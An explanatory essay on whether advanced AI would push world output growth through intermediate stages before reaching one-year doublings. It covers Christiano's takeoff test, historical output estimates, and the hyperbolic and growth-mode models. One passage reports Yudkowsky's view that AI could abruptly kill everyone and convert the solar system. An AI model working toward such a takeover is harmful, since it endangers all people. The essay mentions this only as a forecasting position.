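# Would Advanced AI Accelerate World Economic Growth in Stages?

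## What would it mean for growth to pass through intermediate stages?

World economic output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Some economists and AI researchers think advanced AI could raise this rate until output doubles in a year or less. Those who take the possibility seriously disagree about how growth would get there. It could climb through annual rates near 9%, 19% and 41%, at which output doubles in eight, four and two years, and stay near each rate long enough to complete a doubling. The world would then live through years of unprecedented growth before the most extreme changes arrived. Or growth could rise so steeply that the first one-year doubling begins before any of the slower ones has finished. In that case, an economy much like today's would turn into one that doubles every year, with little transition.

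Current growth is at the bottom of this range. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) October forecast of 3.1% growth in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. The 2026 figure is slightly above the 3.0% in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026). Growth would have to nearly triple to reach even the eight-year doubling rate.

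### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces for final use in a year. To avoid double counting, it includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. Real growth is the percentage change in inflation-adjusted output. If an economy produces only bread and bakes 100 loaves one year and 103 the next, its real growth is 3%, even if the price of bread doubled.

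Doubling time is how long output takes to double at a given growth rate. At a constant annual rate g, written as a fraction, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage rate. This works well at 3%, where it gives 23 years, but badly at high rates. At 100%, it gives 0.7 years, when the correct answer is one year.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after four years (start = 1) |
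|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.04 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.08 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.13 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.22 |
| 9.1% | 8 years | 1.41 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.86 |
| 41.4% | 2 years | 4 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

Writers on the subject commonly call growth of 30% a year or more "explosive".

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. An economy of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 103, then 106.1, then 109.3, and every doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling is shorter than the one before. If the rate is proportional to output, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a doubling that takes 20 years is followed by doublings that take 10, 5 and 2.5 years. The infinite series adds up to 40 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output. No real economy can reach that point,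 so a hyperbola can describe growth only for a limited period.

Whether an economy can accelerate at all depends partly on its total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists use it as their measure of technology. If a better seed raises a farm's grain harvest from 100 to 110 tonnes with the same ten workers and two tractors, the farm's total factor productivity has risen by 10%.

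The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If drivers become 10% more expensive relative to lorries, and haulage firms respond by using 5% fewer drivers per lorry, the elasticity is about 0.5. If every lorry needs exactly one driver, the elasticity is zero, and a firm with ten drivers can run at most ten lorries, however many it owns. The scarce input limits output when the elasticity is below one, but plenty of the other input can largely make up for the shortage when it is above one.

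### Christiano's test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the dispute over whether growth would pass through intermediate stages into a yes-or-no question. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as a future with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it does so. He added a parallel version, an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and an "etc." to extend the pattern. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought somewhat weaker AI would come first and would already be very valuable.

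Any period of twelve months or four years counts, even if it doesn't start in January. The growth can have any cause, since the test doesn't mention AI. An economy can also pass without spending time at every intermediate growth rate. One whose growth rate jumped from 3% to 19%, stayed there for ten years and then jumped to 100% would pass both versions without lingering near 9% or 41%.

The test is meaningful only if the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval starts. Kokotajlo generalised the test for the research group AI Impacts to compare it with historical output. His version explicitly requires a doubling in 4n years or less to be complete before the doubling in n years begins.

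To see why, suppose output grows by 3% a year for decades and then suddenly doubles in a single year. The test should catch a change this abrupt. But output also doubles over the four years that end about seven weeks before the doubling year is over, because they include most of that year's growth as well as a little more than three years of ordinary growth. If the two intervals may overlap, this counts as a four-year doubling that came first, and the path passes the test. Almost any path would pass, because a four-year interval can always include most of the explosive year.

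The forecasting platform Metaculus has asked its users both versions of the question. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) keeps Christiano's wording. The title of Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) compares when the two doublings finish, which, read literally, allows them to overlap.

When growth never slows down, the strict reading requires only that the doubling that ends just as the first one-year doubling begins take four years or less.

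Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) treats fast takeoff as the negation of Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, but points out a third possibility, that world output never doubles within a year. Growth could stay near 3%, or it could rise to 19% and stop there, which would be an intermediate stage with no faster one after it. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the belief that growth will not accelerate to a very high level, perhaps 30% a year, after the development of AI.

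### Why "slow" means sooner

In Christiano's sense, a slow takeoff has large effects earlier than a fast one. Suppose superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 in both cases. In the slow takeoff, output might already be doubling every four years in the mid-2030s because weaker systems are in wide use. In the fast takeoff, growth might still be 3% a year in 2039. At every date before 2040, the world with the slow takeoff is more transformed. Christiano pictured a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. At 3,000%, output doubles about every ten weeks.

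Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI could arrive abruptly and kill everyone, objected to this way of putting it. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that the two sides disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so the large effects may come early relative to superintelligence but late relative to today. He is right about the timing, but the definition does not depend on it, because the test compares only the order of two events. Yudkowsky also rejected the picture of growth at 3,000%. He mainly expected growth near 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no economic boom first. If the machines' later conversion of the solar system counts as output, that path fails the test. If it does not, there is no one-year doubling to assess.

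The terminology still causes confusion. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* warns that newcomers, including policymakers, will take "slow" to mean "a long time from now". The post argues that a gradual takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, since AI at each stage helps to build the next, and it proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A commenter replied that those words are also incomplete, because progress could be perfectly smooth and still go from the first transformative systems to superhuman ones within a year.

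The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" and "fast" takeoff in a different sense, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured the time between a system at roughly human level and one vastly more capable than all of humanity together. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* explains that he modelled the rate of change in a system's intelligence as "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. Economic output is not part of this equation, so the same future can be classed differently under Bostrom's definitions and Christiano's. If output doubled over four years and then again in one, while AI went from human level to superintelligence in eighteen months, the takeoff would be slow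 for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom.

### How quickly can growth accelerate and still pass?

We can see how steep a path the test permits in the simple case where the growth rate rises by a constant factor x each year. The calculation is easiest with the logarithmic growth rate, ln(1 + g), because logarithmic rates add up from year to year, whereas percentages compound. Output doubles when the logarithmic rates sum to ln 2, or about 0.693, whether that takes one year or four.

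In the first year-long interval that brings a doubling, logarithmic growth is ln 2. In the year before it, growth was smaller by the factor x, so it was ln 2 / x. One year further back it was ln 2 / x², and so on. Since growth is always rising, no four-year interval that ends before the doubling year can beat the four years immediately before it. The path passes if those four years add up to at least one doubling:

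ln 2 × (1/x + 1/x² + 1/x³ + 1/x⁴) ≥ ln 2

Dividing both sides by ln 2 leaves

1/x + 1/x² + 1/x³ + 1/x⁴ ≥ 1

The left side shrinks as x grows, from 1.03 at x = 1.9 to 0.94 at x = 2, and equals 1 when x is about 1.93. Growth passes if it rises by a smaller factor than this each year and fails if it rises by a larger one, whatever level it started from.

The table follows one path on each side of the line, with the growth rates turned back into ordinary percentages.

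| | x = 1.5 | x = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 14.7% | 3.0% |
| Three years before | 22.8% | 6.7% |
| Two years before | 36.1% | 15.4% |
| One year before | 58.7% | 37.0% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 100% |
| Output after the four earlier years (start = 1) | 3.04 | 1.74 |
| Result | passes | fails |

With x = 1.5, output triples in the four years before the doubling year, so the path passes easily. Growth is near 3% about eight years before the doubling year. With x = 2.2, growth rises from its present rate to 100% in four years. Output grows by 74% over that time, which is extraordinary by historical standards but less than a doubling, so the path fails. At the threshold between passing and failing, the climb from a 3% year to a doubling year takes about 4.8 years.

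The figure of 1.93 belongs to the logarithmic rate. If the ordinary percentage rises by a constant factor instead, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of about 2.2. (The percentages in the failing column grow by more than that at every step.)

Christiano's eight-before-two version is stricter on paths of this kind. Growth rises by a factor of x² from one two-year block to the next, so x² has to stay below 1.93 and x below about 1.39. The path with x = 1.5 passes the four-before-one test but fails this one, because output grows by only about 70% in the eight years before its first two-year doubling. Christiano's definition introduces the eight-before-two version with the word "similarly", but the two versions differ on these paths. They agree on a hyperbolic path, where doubling times shrink by a fixed ratio. Such a path passes all versions of the test if each doubling takes at least a quarter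 as long as the one before.

Holding x constant is a simplification that may not fit an economy with AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the possibility that AI improves steadily for years while its share of output stays too small to notice, and then dominates output almost at once. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, gives a numerical example. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, AI output might run 1.2, 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output then rises from 101 to 200 over the first four years and from 200 to 400 in the fifth. The four-year rise is just short of a doubling, but growth of even 3% a year in human output would make it a full one. In this model, the line between a slow and a fast takeoff lies almost exactly where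 AI output triples each year. The reply adds that its writer's remaining probability of a fast takeoff was mostly on worlds close to that line, where a small change in AI's growth, or in how statisticians value its output, would reverse the result.

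## Has world growth accelerated smoothly in the past?

World output once took tens of thousands of years to double. In the first millennium AD a doubling took about a thousand years, and the one that ended in 1975 took about fifteen. This acceleration could have followed a smooth curve or come in a few sudden jumps. If each doubling has always taken only somewhat less time than the one before, skipping the intermediate stages would be unprecedented. The available estimates show no failure of Christiano's test after about 3000 BC. However, the estimates for years before 1500 are largely guesswork, and growth has slowed since the 1960s, whereas on the simplest smooth curve it would have kept rising.

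### How economists estimate ancient output

Governments began to compile GDP only around the 1930s, so economists have to reconstruct earlier figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares the available series and finds only two that come close to best practice, one by the economist J. Bradford De Long and the other by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

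De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per head. He used Maddison's income estimates from 1820 onwards and inferred income for earlier dates from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of income per head went with an extra percentage point of annual world population growth, and De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier. This gave him an income of $404 per head in AD 1, in 1990 dollars, which implies a world economy of about $69 billion for a population of 170 million.

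De Long's output series contains little information before 1820 beyond the population estimates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also questions whether income can be inferred from population. De Long measured the relationship between them in a period when incomes were rising above subsistence, then applied it to millennia when most people lived close to subsistence.

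De Long also published two estimates of output growth between 1800 and 2000. He estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since then by four to allow for them. Output grew 234-fold in this adjusted series, which he preferred, and 59-fold without the adjustment. He called the unadjusted series "ex-Nordhaus", after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures miss most of the benefit of new goods.

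Maddison, in *The World Economy*, took his estimates back to AD 1. After his death, economists at Groningen continued the work as the Maddison Project. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, the project's current figures for AD 1 all come from a 2009 paper on the Roman Empire by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. For the period that mattered most to them, Scheidel and Friesen had one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt and three sources for the wages of unskilled workers. They concluded that the average Roman consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of grain a year. If subsistence takes 390 kg a year and that amount is worth $400, average consumption was about $700 a head. The economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures for before 1820 fictions, "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". He thought the medieval figures were far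 too low, because English labourers in the 1440s earned several times what they needed to survive. The Maddison Project has since replaced its British estimates.

The two series differ even on when incomes rose. In Maddison's, average income falls from $467 to $453 between AD 1 and 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. In De Long's, most of the rise comes in the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, with very little more by 1500.

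Population estimates agree much better, rarely differing by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are right because, as Roodman explains, later scholars mostly copied or adjusted earlier numbers. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the centuries before 1500, and De Long's population figures come largely from the same atlas. HYDE, a population database for climate modelling, gives a possible error of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

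### Did any past doubling fail the test?

Kokotajlo generalised the test to any period. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he used world output estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from De Long. For each date, he calculated how long output had taken to double and checked whether, before that doubling began, output had already completed a doubling that took at most four times as long.

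He found two apparent failures:

- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years. There is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.
- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled within 4,000.

The first coincides with the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC. Kokotajlo considered it likely but not certain, because the record has so few entries. He calculated that at the pace of the preceding 15,000 years, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, far more than the 24,000 that the test allows. But De Long's table has only four dates up to and including 10,000 BC, so a burst of growth followed by a collapse could fall between two of them and not appear in the data. The earliest figures are also based on what the economist Robin Hanson, who models growth as a sequence of separate modes, called "forty year old speculations"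 (Hanson 2000).

The second failure is narrow at the dates Kokotajlo gives. In De Long's preferred series, output rose by 79% in the 4,000 years before 4000 BC. If output in 4000 BC was 12% higher than De Long thought, it doubled in those years and the failure disappears. The failure is clearer if we start a thousand years earlier, in 5000 BC. Interpolating between De Long's dates gives a doubling in about 1,400 years from then, after growth of less than 40% in the previous 5,600. But De Long's authorities disagree more about 5000 BC than about any other date. One of them, Kenneth Blaxter, put the population eight times higher than the rest did. If he was right, the world economy shrank over the next two thousand years instead of tripling.

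A third candidate, the recovery after the Black Death, does not count as a failure. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it did double in the 1,200 years up to 1200, before a slump. De Long's figures also show a much faster doubling in the five centuries before 500 BC.

AI Impacts lists no failure after 3000 BC, so the industrial revolution passed the test. In De Long's ex-Nordhaus series, the doubling that began in 1850 took about 46 years, and output had nearly tripled in the 184 years (four times 46) before it. This result is much more robust than the ancient ones. Even if world output in the 1660s was 40% higher than De Long estimated, it still doubled by 1850.

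Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* has its own list of doublings from the same ex-Nordhaus series. The last column below gives the length of each doubling as a fraction of the previous one.

| Doubling ends | Length in years | Compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.60 |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1900 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 1960 | 20 | 0.50 |
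| 1975 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 1995 | 20 | 1.33 |

Each doubling on the list took at least a third as long as the one before it, and the test allows as little as a quarter. Christiano concluded that the acceleration had been gradual, even around the industrial revolution. He pointed out that the two great "revolutions" fill about half of history when time is measured in doublings instead of years.

The last rows of the table fit Christiano's view poorly. In De Long's figures, world output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s but 3.3% a year in the late 1990s. Christiano acknowledged the slowdown but still thought "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". He described a possible future in which a 20-year doubling of output ends in 2025 and the next doublings take 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he said he had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. That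 path would easily pass his test. If it began in 2025, output would have to grow by about 7% a year from now until 2035, more than twice the current rate.

A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, suggesting that humanity may already have seen its fastest growth. The commenter argued that the world economy had doubled about four times since 1955 while its growth rate fell by nearly half, whereas the underlying growth rate had risen over any earlier run of four doublings.

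### The hyperbolic model

A single equation can describe the long acceleration:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy or the population, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. For any B above 0, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

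In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population. They reasoned that exponential growth ignores the effects of interactions between people. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, exponential growth implies that the two combined also grow by 1%, even if they interact. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, and the number of such interactions depends on how many people there are. The fitted curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which they called "doomsday". That date is now only weeks away, and population will still be finite. Population growth slowed within a few years of the article and was down to about 1% a year by 2020.

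*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave the curve an economic explanation. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one farmer can use a better way of ploughing without leaving less of it for others. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Kremer assumed that for most of history, better technology increased the number of people instead of making each of them richer, and the larger population then produced more ideas. This loop makes the population's growth rate proportional to its size, a pattern he found in estimates going back a million years. He also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people developed technology faster, as the loop implies.

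Kremer's regressions put B between 1.0 and 1.2 for population, depending on the specification. He used growth between one observation and the next, but treated the random part of each observation as a separate error. Roodman objected that shocks do not work like this. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and its size then affects growth in every later decade. He therefore put the randomness inside the growth process itself:

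change in output = s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y + random shock

The first term is growth from reinvested output. The second allows for a constant rate of decay or improvement, regardless of the economy's size. The shocks arrive continuously and get larger as the economy grows. Each run of the model gives a different history. The wheel might come a thousand years early in one run and never in another. Roodman chose a form for the shocks that let him calculate the probability of any level of output at any later date, then looked for the values of s, B, δ and the shock size that made the actual record most likely.

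His preferred estimate, based on output since 10,000 BC, is B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Observed output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a good fit for an equation with four parameters. Half of the simulations starting in 2019 reach infinite output by 2047, and this median date has a standard error of eight years. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

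The estimate of B is robust to some large changes in the data. Roodman raised and lowered all the past figures by their possible errors, so that the oldest changed by a factor of 2.7, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade lowered it to 0.43. The explosion date is less robust. When he ended the data in 2000 and switched to De Long's series, the median explosion year was 2022, but growth did not explode that year.

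Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and he listed three things the equation leaves out that would matter long before then. Real investment and invention take time, so the formula's continuous growth may be a fair approximation at 1% a year but not at 1% an hour. People would also change how much they save and invest as their circumstances changed. And production on Earth can use only so much energy. In one simulation he let economic activity deplete natural resources, and output collapsed to zero instead of exploding.

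He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is less stable than it seems from two centuries of fairly steady growth. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might crash. He presents the projection as an "outside view", a forecast from broad historical patterns that ignores the details of the present. He argues that such a forecast should temper forecasts based on current trends, but not replace them.

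### What the curve implies for the test

How long a doubling takes on a smooth hyperbolic path depends on B and on the growth rate g at its start. Integrating the equation gives

doubling time = (1 − 2^−B) / (B × g)

with g as a logarithmic rate. From the start of one doubling to the start of the next, y doubles and g rises by a factor of 2^B. Nothing else in the formula changes, so each doubling takes 2^B times less than the one before.

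The doubling just before a one-year doubling therefore lasts 2^B years. The path passes Christiano's test if that is four years or less, which means B is at most 2. The eight-before-two version has the same threshold. The pace s determines when the explosion comes but doesn't affect whether there are intermediate stages.

| B | Where the value comes from | Doubling before a one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
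| 0.43 | Roodman, output, annual data after 1950 | 1.3 years |
| 0.55 | Roodman, output, preferred estimate | 1.5 years |
| 1 | Growth rate proportional to size | 2 years |
| 1.22 | Kremer, population up to 1960 | 2.3 years |
| 1.70 | Roodman, output per head | 3.2 years |
| 2 | Threshold between passing and failing | 4 years |

At B = 0.55 the path passes easily. The doublings before the first one-year doubling take about 21, 14, 9.8, 6.7, 4.6, 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 years. Output more than quadruples in the last four years before the one-year doubling begins. Together, the listed doublings take about 63 years, and the first is close to the present pace.

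Only the estimate for output per head is near the threshold. Its standard error is 0.34, so the true value could easily be 2. But the test concerns total output, and the equation fits output per head badly. Average income barely changed for millennia and then rose rapidly. When Roodman ran the fitted model from 10,000 BC, the typical simulation exploded by 6600 BC.

By the same algebra, the time left until infinity on a smooth path is 1 / (B × g). For infinity to arrive in 2047, 28 years after 2019, with B at 0.55, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Roodman's model gives such an early date because it works only from the level of output, which is now so high that the model predicts much faster growth than we see. If we keep his B and start from today's growth of about 3%, the date moves to the 2080s. This calculation is only approximate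 because it ignores the random shocks. Treating 2047 as a forecast assumes that growth will quickly return to a curve it left more than half a century ago.

The threshold of 2 applies to the smooth curve. With shocks, a path can fail at any B if growth stays low for long enough and then jumps. World output has departed from the curve in both directions. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. That departure was not large enough for the industrial revolution to skip a stage. Since 1960, observed output has been progressively lower within the range the model predicted.

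### Can such poor data show a trend?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book. Newer archaeological series infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and the best-grounded of these were weakly in tension with the hyperbolic pattern. Garfinkel also questioned Kremer's mechanism, because re-estimating one of its main parameters on more recent data can make the hyperbolic prediction disappear. From his reading on early agriculture, he thought the model exaggerated how much innovation had driven growth. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks this could have been a single transition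 between growth regimes, which would give much less reason to expect a further explosion.

Ancient population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated between 10,000 BC and 1500. De Long gives world population as 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 in the second, so growth appears to have accelerated. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more than De Long's figure, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed. The HYDE compilers consider an error of this size possible.

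In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. That removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but he did not think it favoured sudden jumps. He argued that a model with three exponential eras should fit the data better than a hyperbola because it has more parameters, yet it fits the reliable data after 1500 terribly. The growth rate kept rising through those centuries, when under that model it should have settled at a new constant level. He conceded that the recent slowdown is evidence against his own view, since it would be surprising on a hyperbolic path but not in an exponential era.

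Roodman raised a different objection in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. He said Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1), but growth accelerates towards infinity at any B above 0, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out such acceleration. He also objected that nobody can tell which of two curves fits better without a theory of the errors, because any curve fits if the errors are allowed to be large enough. Even so, he found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and gave real weight to the possibility that the episodes are over.

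Holden Karnofsky, who has used the long acceleration to argue that this could be humanity's most important century, called the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair for total output between 1500 and 1960, but before 1500 the errors in the data are larger than the differences between the rival theories. The case for a smooth hyperbola therefore rests on less than five centuries, dominated by the industrial revolution. The argument matters less for Christiano's test, because several slower doublings came before the industrial revolution's fastest one, whether it continued an old trend or was a one-off transition.

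### Steady growth and falling fertility

The best data we have show hardly any acceleration at the technological frontier. Income per head in the United States, which has been near that frontier for most of its history, has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World output accelerated for much of that time because population growth rose from about 0.6% a year in the early nineteenth century to 2% in the 1960s, and because poorer countries began to catch up with richer ones. Neither can continue forever. Population growth is already falling, and countries slow down once they catch up, as Japan did.

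Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard growth models produce steady growth by assuming that some input, such as technology or the workforce, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When he removed that assumption and let output feed back into every input, including technology, growth at a constant positive rate became almost impossible, and the economy either shrank or accelerated without limit. Steady population growth would be the most natural outside source of steady economic growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept growing steadily. So the steady growth could be a departure, lasting a century or two, from a longer acceleration.

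It could, but we can't tell from the argument when the departure would end. A regularity that has held through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet is good evidence about the next few decades, even if economists cannot explain it.

Falling fertility is a bigger problem for the hyperbolic model because it breaks the link between output and population growth in Kremer's loop. Richer societies used to have more surviving children, but now they have fewer. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output therefore no longer adds inventors by increasing the population. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median explosion year moved from 2047 to 2175.

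A partial reply is that as technology raised the value of education, parents had fewer children and invested more in each one. Roodman built a model in which better technology lowers fertility and raises education by matching amounts, and output still exploded. By his condition for instability, the model economy could explode even without the gain in education, because output still adds people faster than better technology discourages births. However, he chose those numbers for illustration and did not estimate them, and actual population growth has been falling. AI could restore the link from output to research more directly, if output can be used to build machines that do the work of researchers. Without AI or something like it, the mechanism that best explains the historical acceleration has stopped working, and anyone who extends the curve is assuming that it will start again.

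### Does productivity only add up?

Economists usually assume that total factor productivity grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that it grows by a fixed amount instead. If American productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That increase was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% forty years later, when the level had reached 2, and 1% after sixty years. On this account, the slowdown that has puzzled economists results from measuring a constant yearly gain as a percentage of a rising level.

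They first fitted both models to the years from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. The additive model's straight line came close, while the exponential model's predictions were much too high. They then ran a longer test on American data from 1890 to 2022, in which each model repeatedly forecast the next ten years and was judged more or less probable depending on its accuracy. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960. By the end, the additive model had nearly all the probability, even when the exponential model was strongly favoured at the start. The additive model also did better in most of a group of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. Taiwan's "miracle" growth was also additive.

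If the pattern holds, the growth rate of productivity will drift towards zero. Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that rises as productivity rises, so these results count even more strongly against it than against ordinary exponential growth. World output would never double in a year, and there would be no takeoff, slow or fast.

Jones and colleagues compared only two models, and they acknowledge that a gentler upward curve than the exponential could also fit. They studied productivity within countries, while Christiano's test uses world output, which also grows when there are more people and machines. Even if productivity grows additively, output per worker curves upward, because higher productivity allows more capital to accumulate.

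The yearly step has also changed size. With productivity set to 1 in 1890, they estimate that the American step was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. An earlier version of the work, *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023), uses British income per head back to 1500 and finds two more breaks, around 1650 and 1830. Philippon connects the three breaks with the first and second industrial revolutions and the spread of electricity. Between breaks, productivity growth in his model does not accelerate, and its percentage rate falls slowly until new technologies raise the step. Jones and colleagues point out that neither the additive nor the exponential model could have forecast the 1930s break. Both models underestimated American productivity for the next twenty years.

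## Has growth instead moved in steps, and would the next step skip stages?

The 1930s break that Jones and colleagues found more than tripled the yearly gain in American productivity. Robin Hanson believes the world economy has gone through far larger steps. In his account, output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate during each growth mode, which lasts centuries or millennia, and then moves to a rate more than a hundred times higher. After another step of that size, output would double every few weeks, and growth might rise too abruptly for a four-year doubling to come first. That depends on how a new kind of economy combines with the old one, and there are only two past examples.

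### Fitting modes to two million years

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. He took most of them from De Long's preferred series. For dates before 10,000 BC, he substituted two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The fits described here come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

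Hanson first modeled world output as a sum of modes, each an economy growing at its own constant rate. A fast mode can exist for a long time without visibly affecting total growth, because it starts out tiny. Once it overtakes the slower mode, it determines how fast the total grows. Hanson needed four modes for a good fit, but he could identify only three of them, as hunting, farming and industry. The fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, came between farming and industry, and seemed to be needed only because a plain sum changes too abruptly to match the gradual rise of industry.

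He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. If a is 1, the formula adds the two outputs. At higher values of a, combined output gets closer to that of the larger mode, so growth switches quickly to the new rate. If a is between 0 and 1, each mode makes the other more productive and the switch takes longer. In this range, the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − a).

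| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Became largest, sum | Doubling time, CES | Became largest, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The CES fit gives a sharp transition to farming (a = 2.4), which Hanson found plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. It gives a very gradual transition to industry (a = 0.094, an elasticity of about 1.1). Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming.

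The average error is 1.7% for the CES fit and 1.8% for the sum, and both have the same number of adjustable parameters. Hanson preferred the CES version. The two fits differ most on the present. In the sum, industry has a doubling time of 15 years and has dominated for over a century. In the CES fit, the world was still partway through the transition in 2000, and growth would keep rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

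### Projecting the next mode

Hanson treated each past speed-up as a sample of what the next one could be. In the CES fit, farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He took a third sample from animal evolution, in which the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The hunting economy doubled about 152 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next economy.

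With the sum of exponentials, the same method gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, a much wider range. A mode in which output doubled every four years would be an intermediate stage. So the prediction that growth will jump to doubling every two weeks depends on choosing between two curves that fit the data almost equally well.

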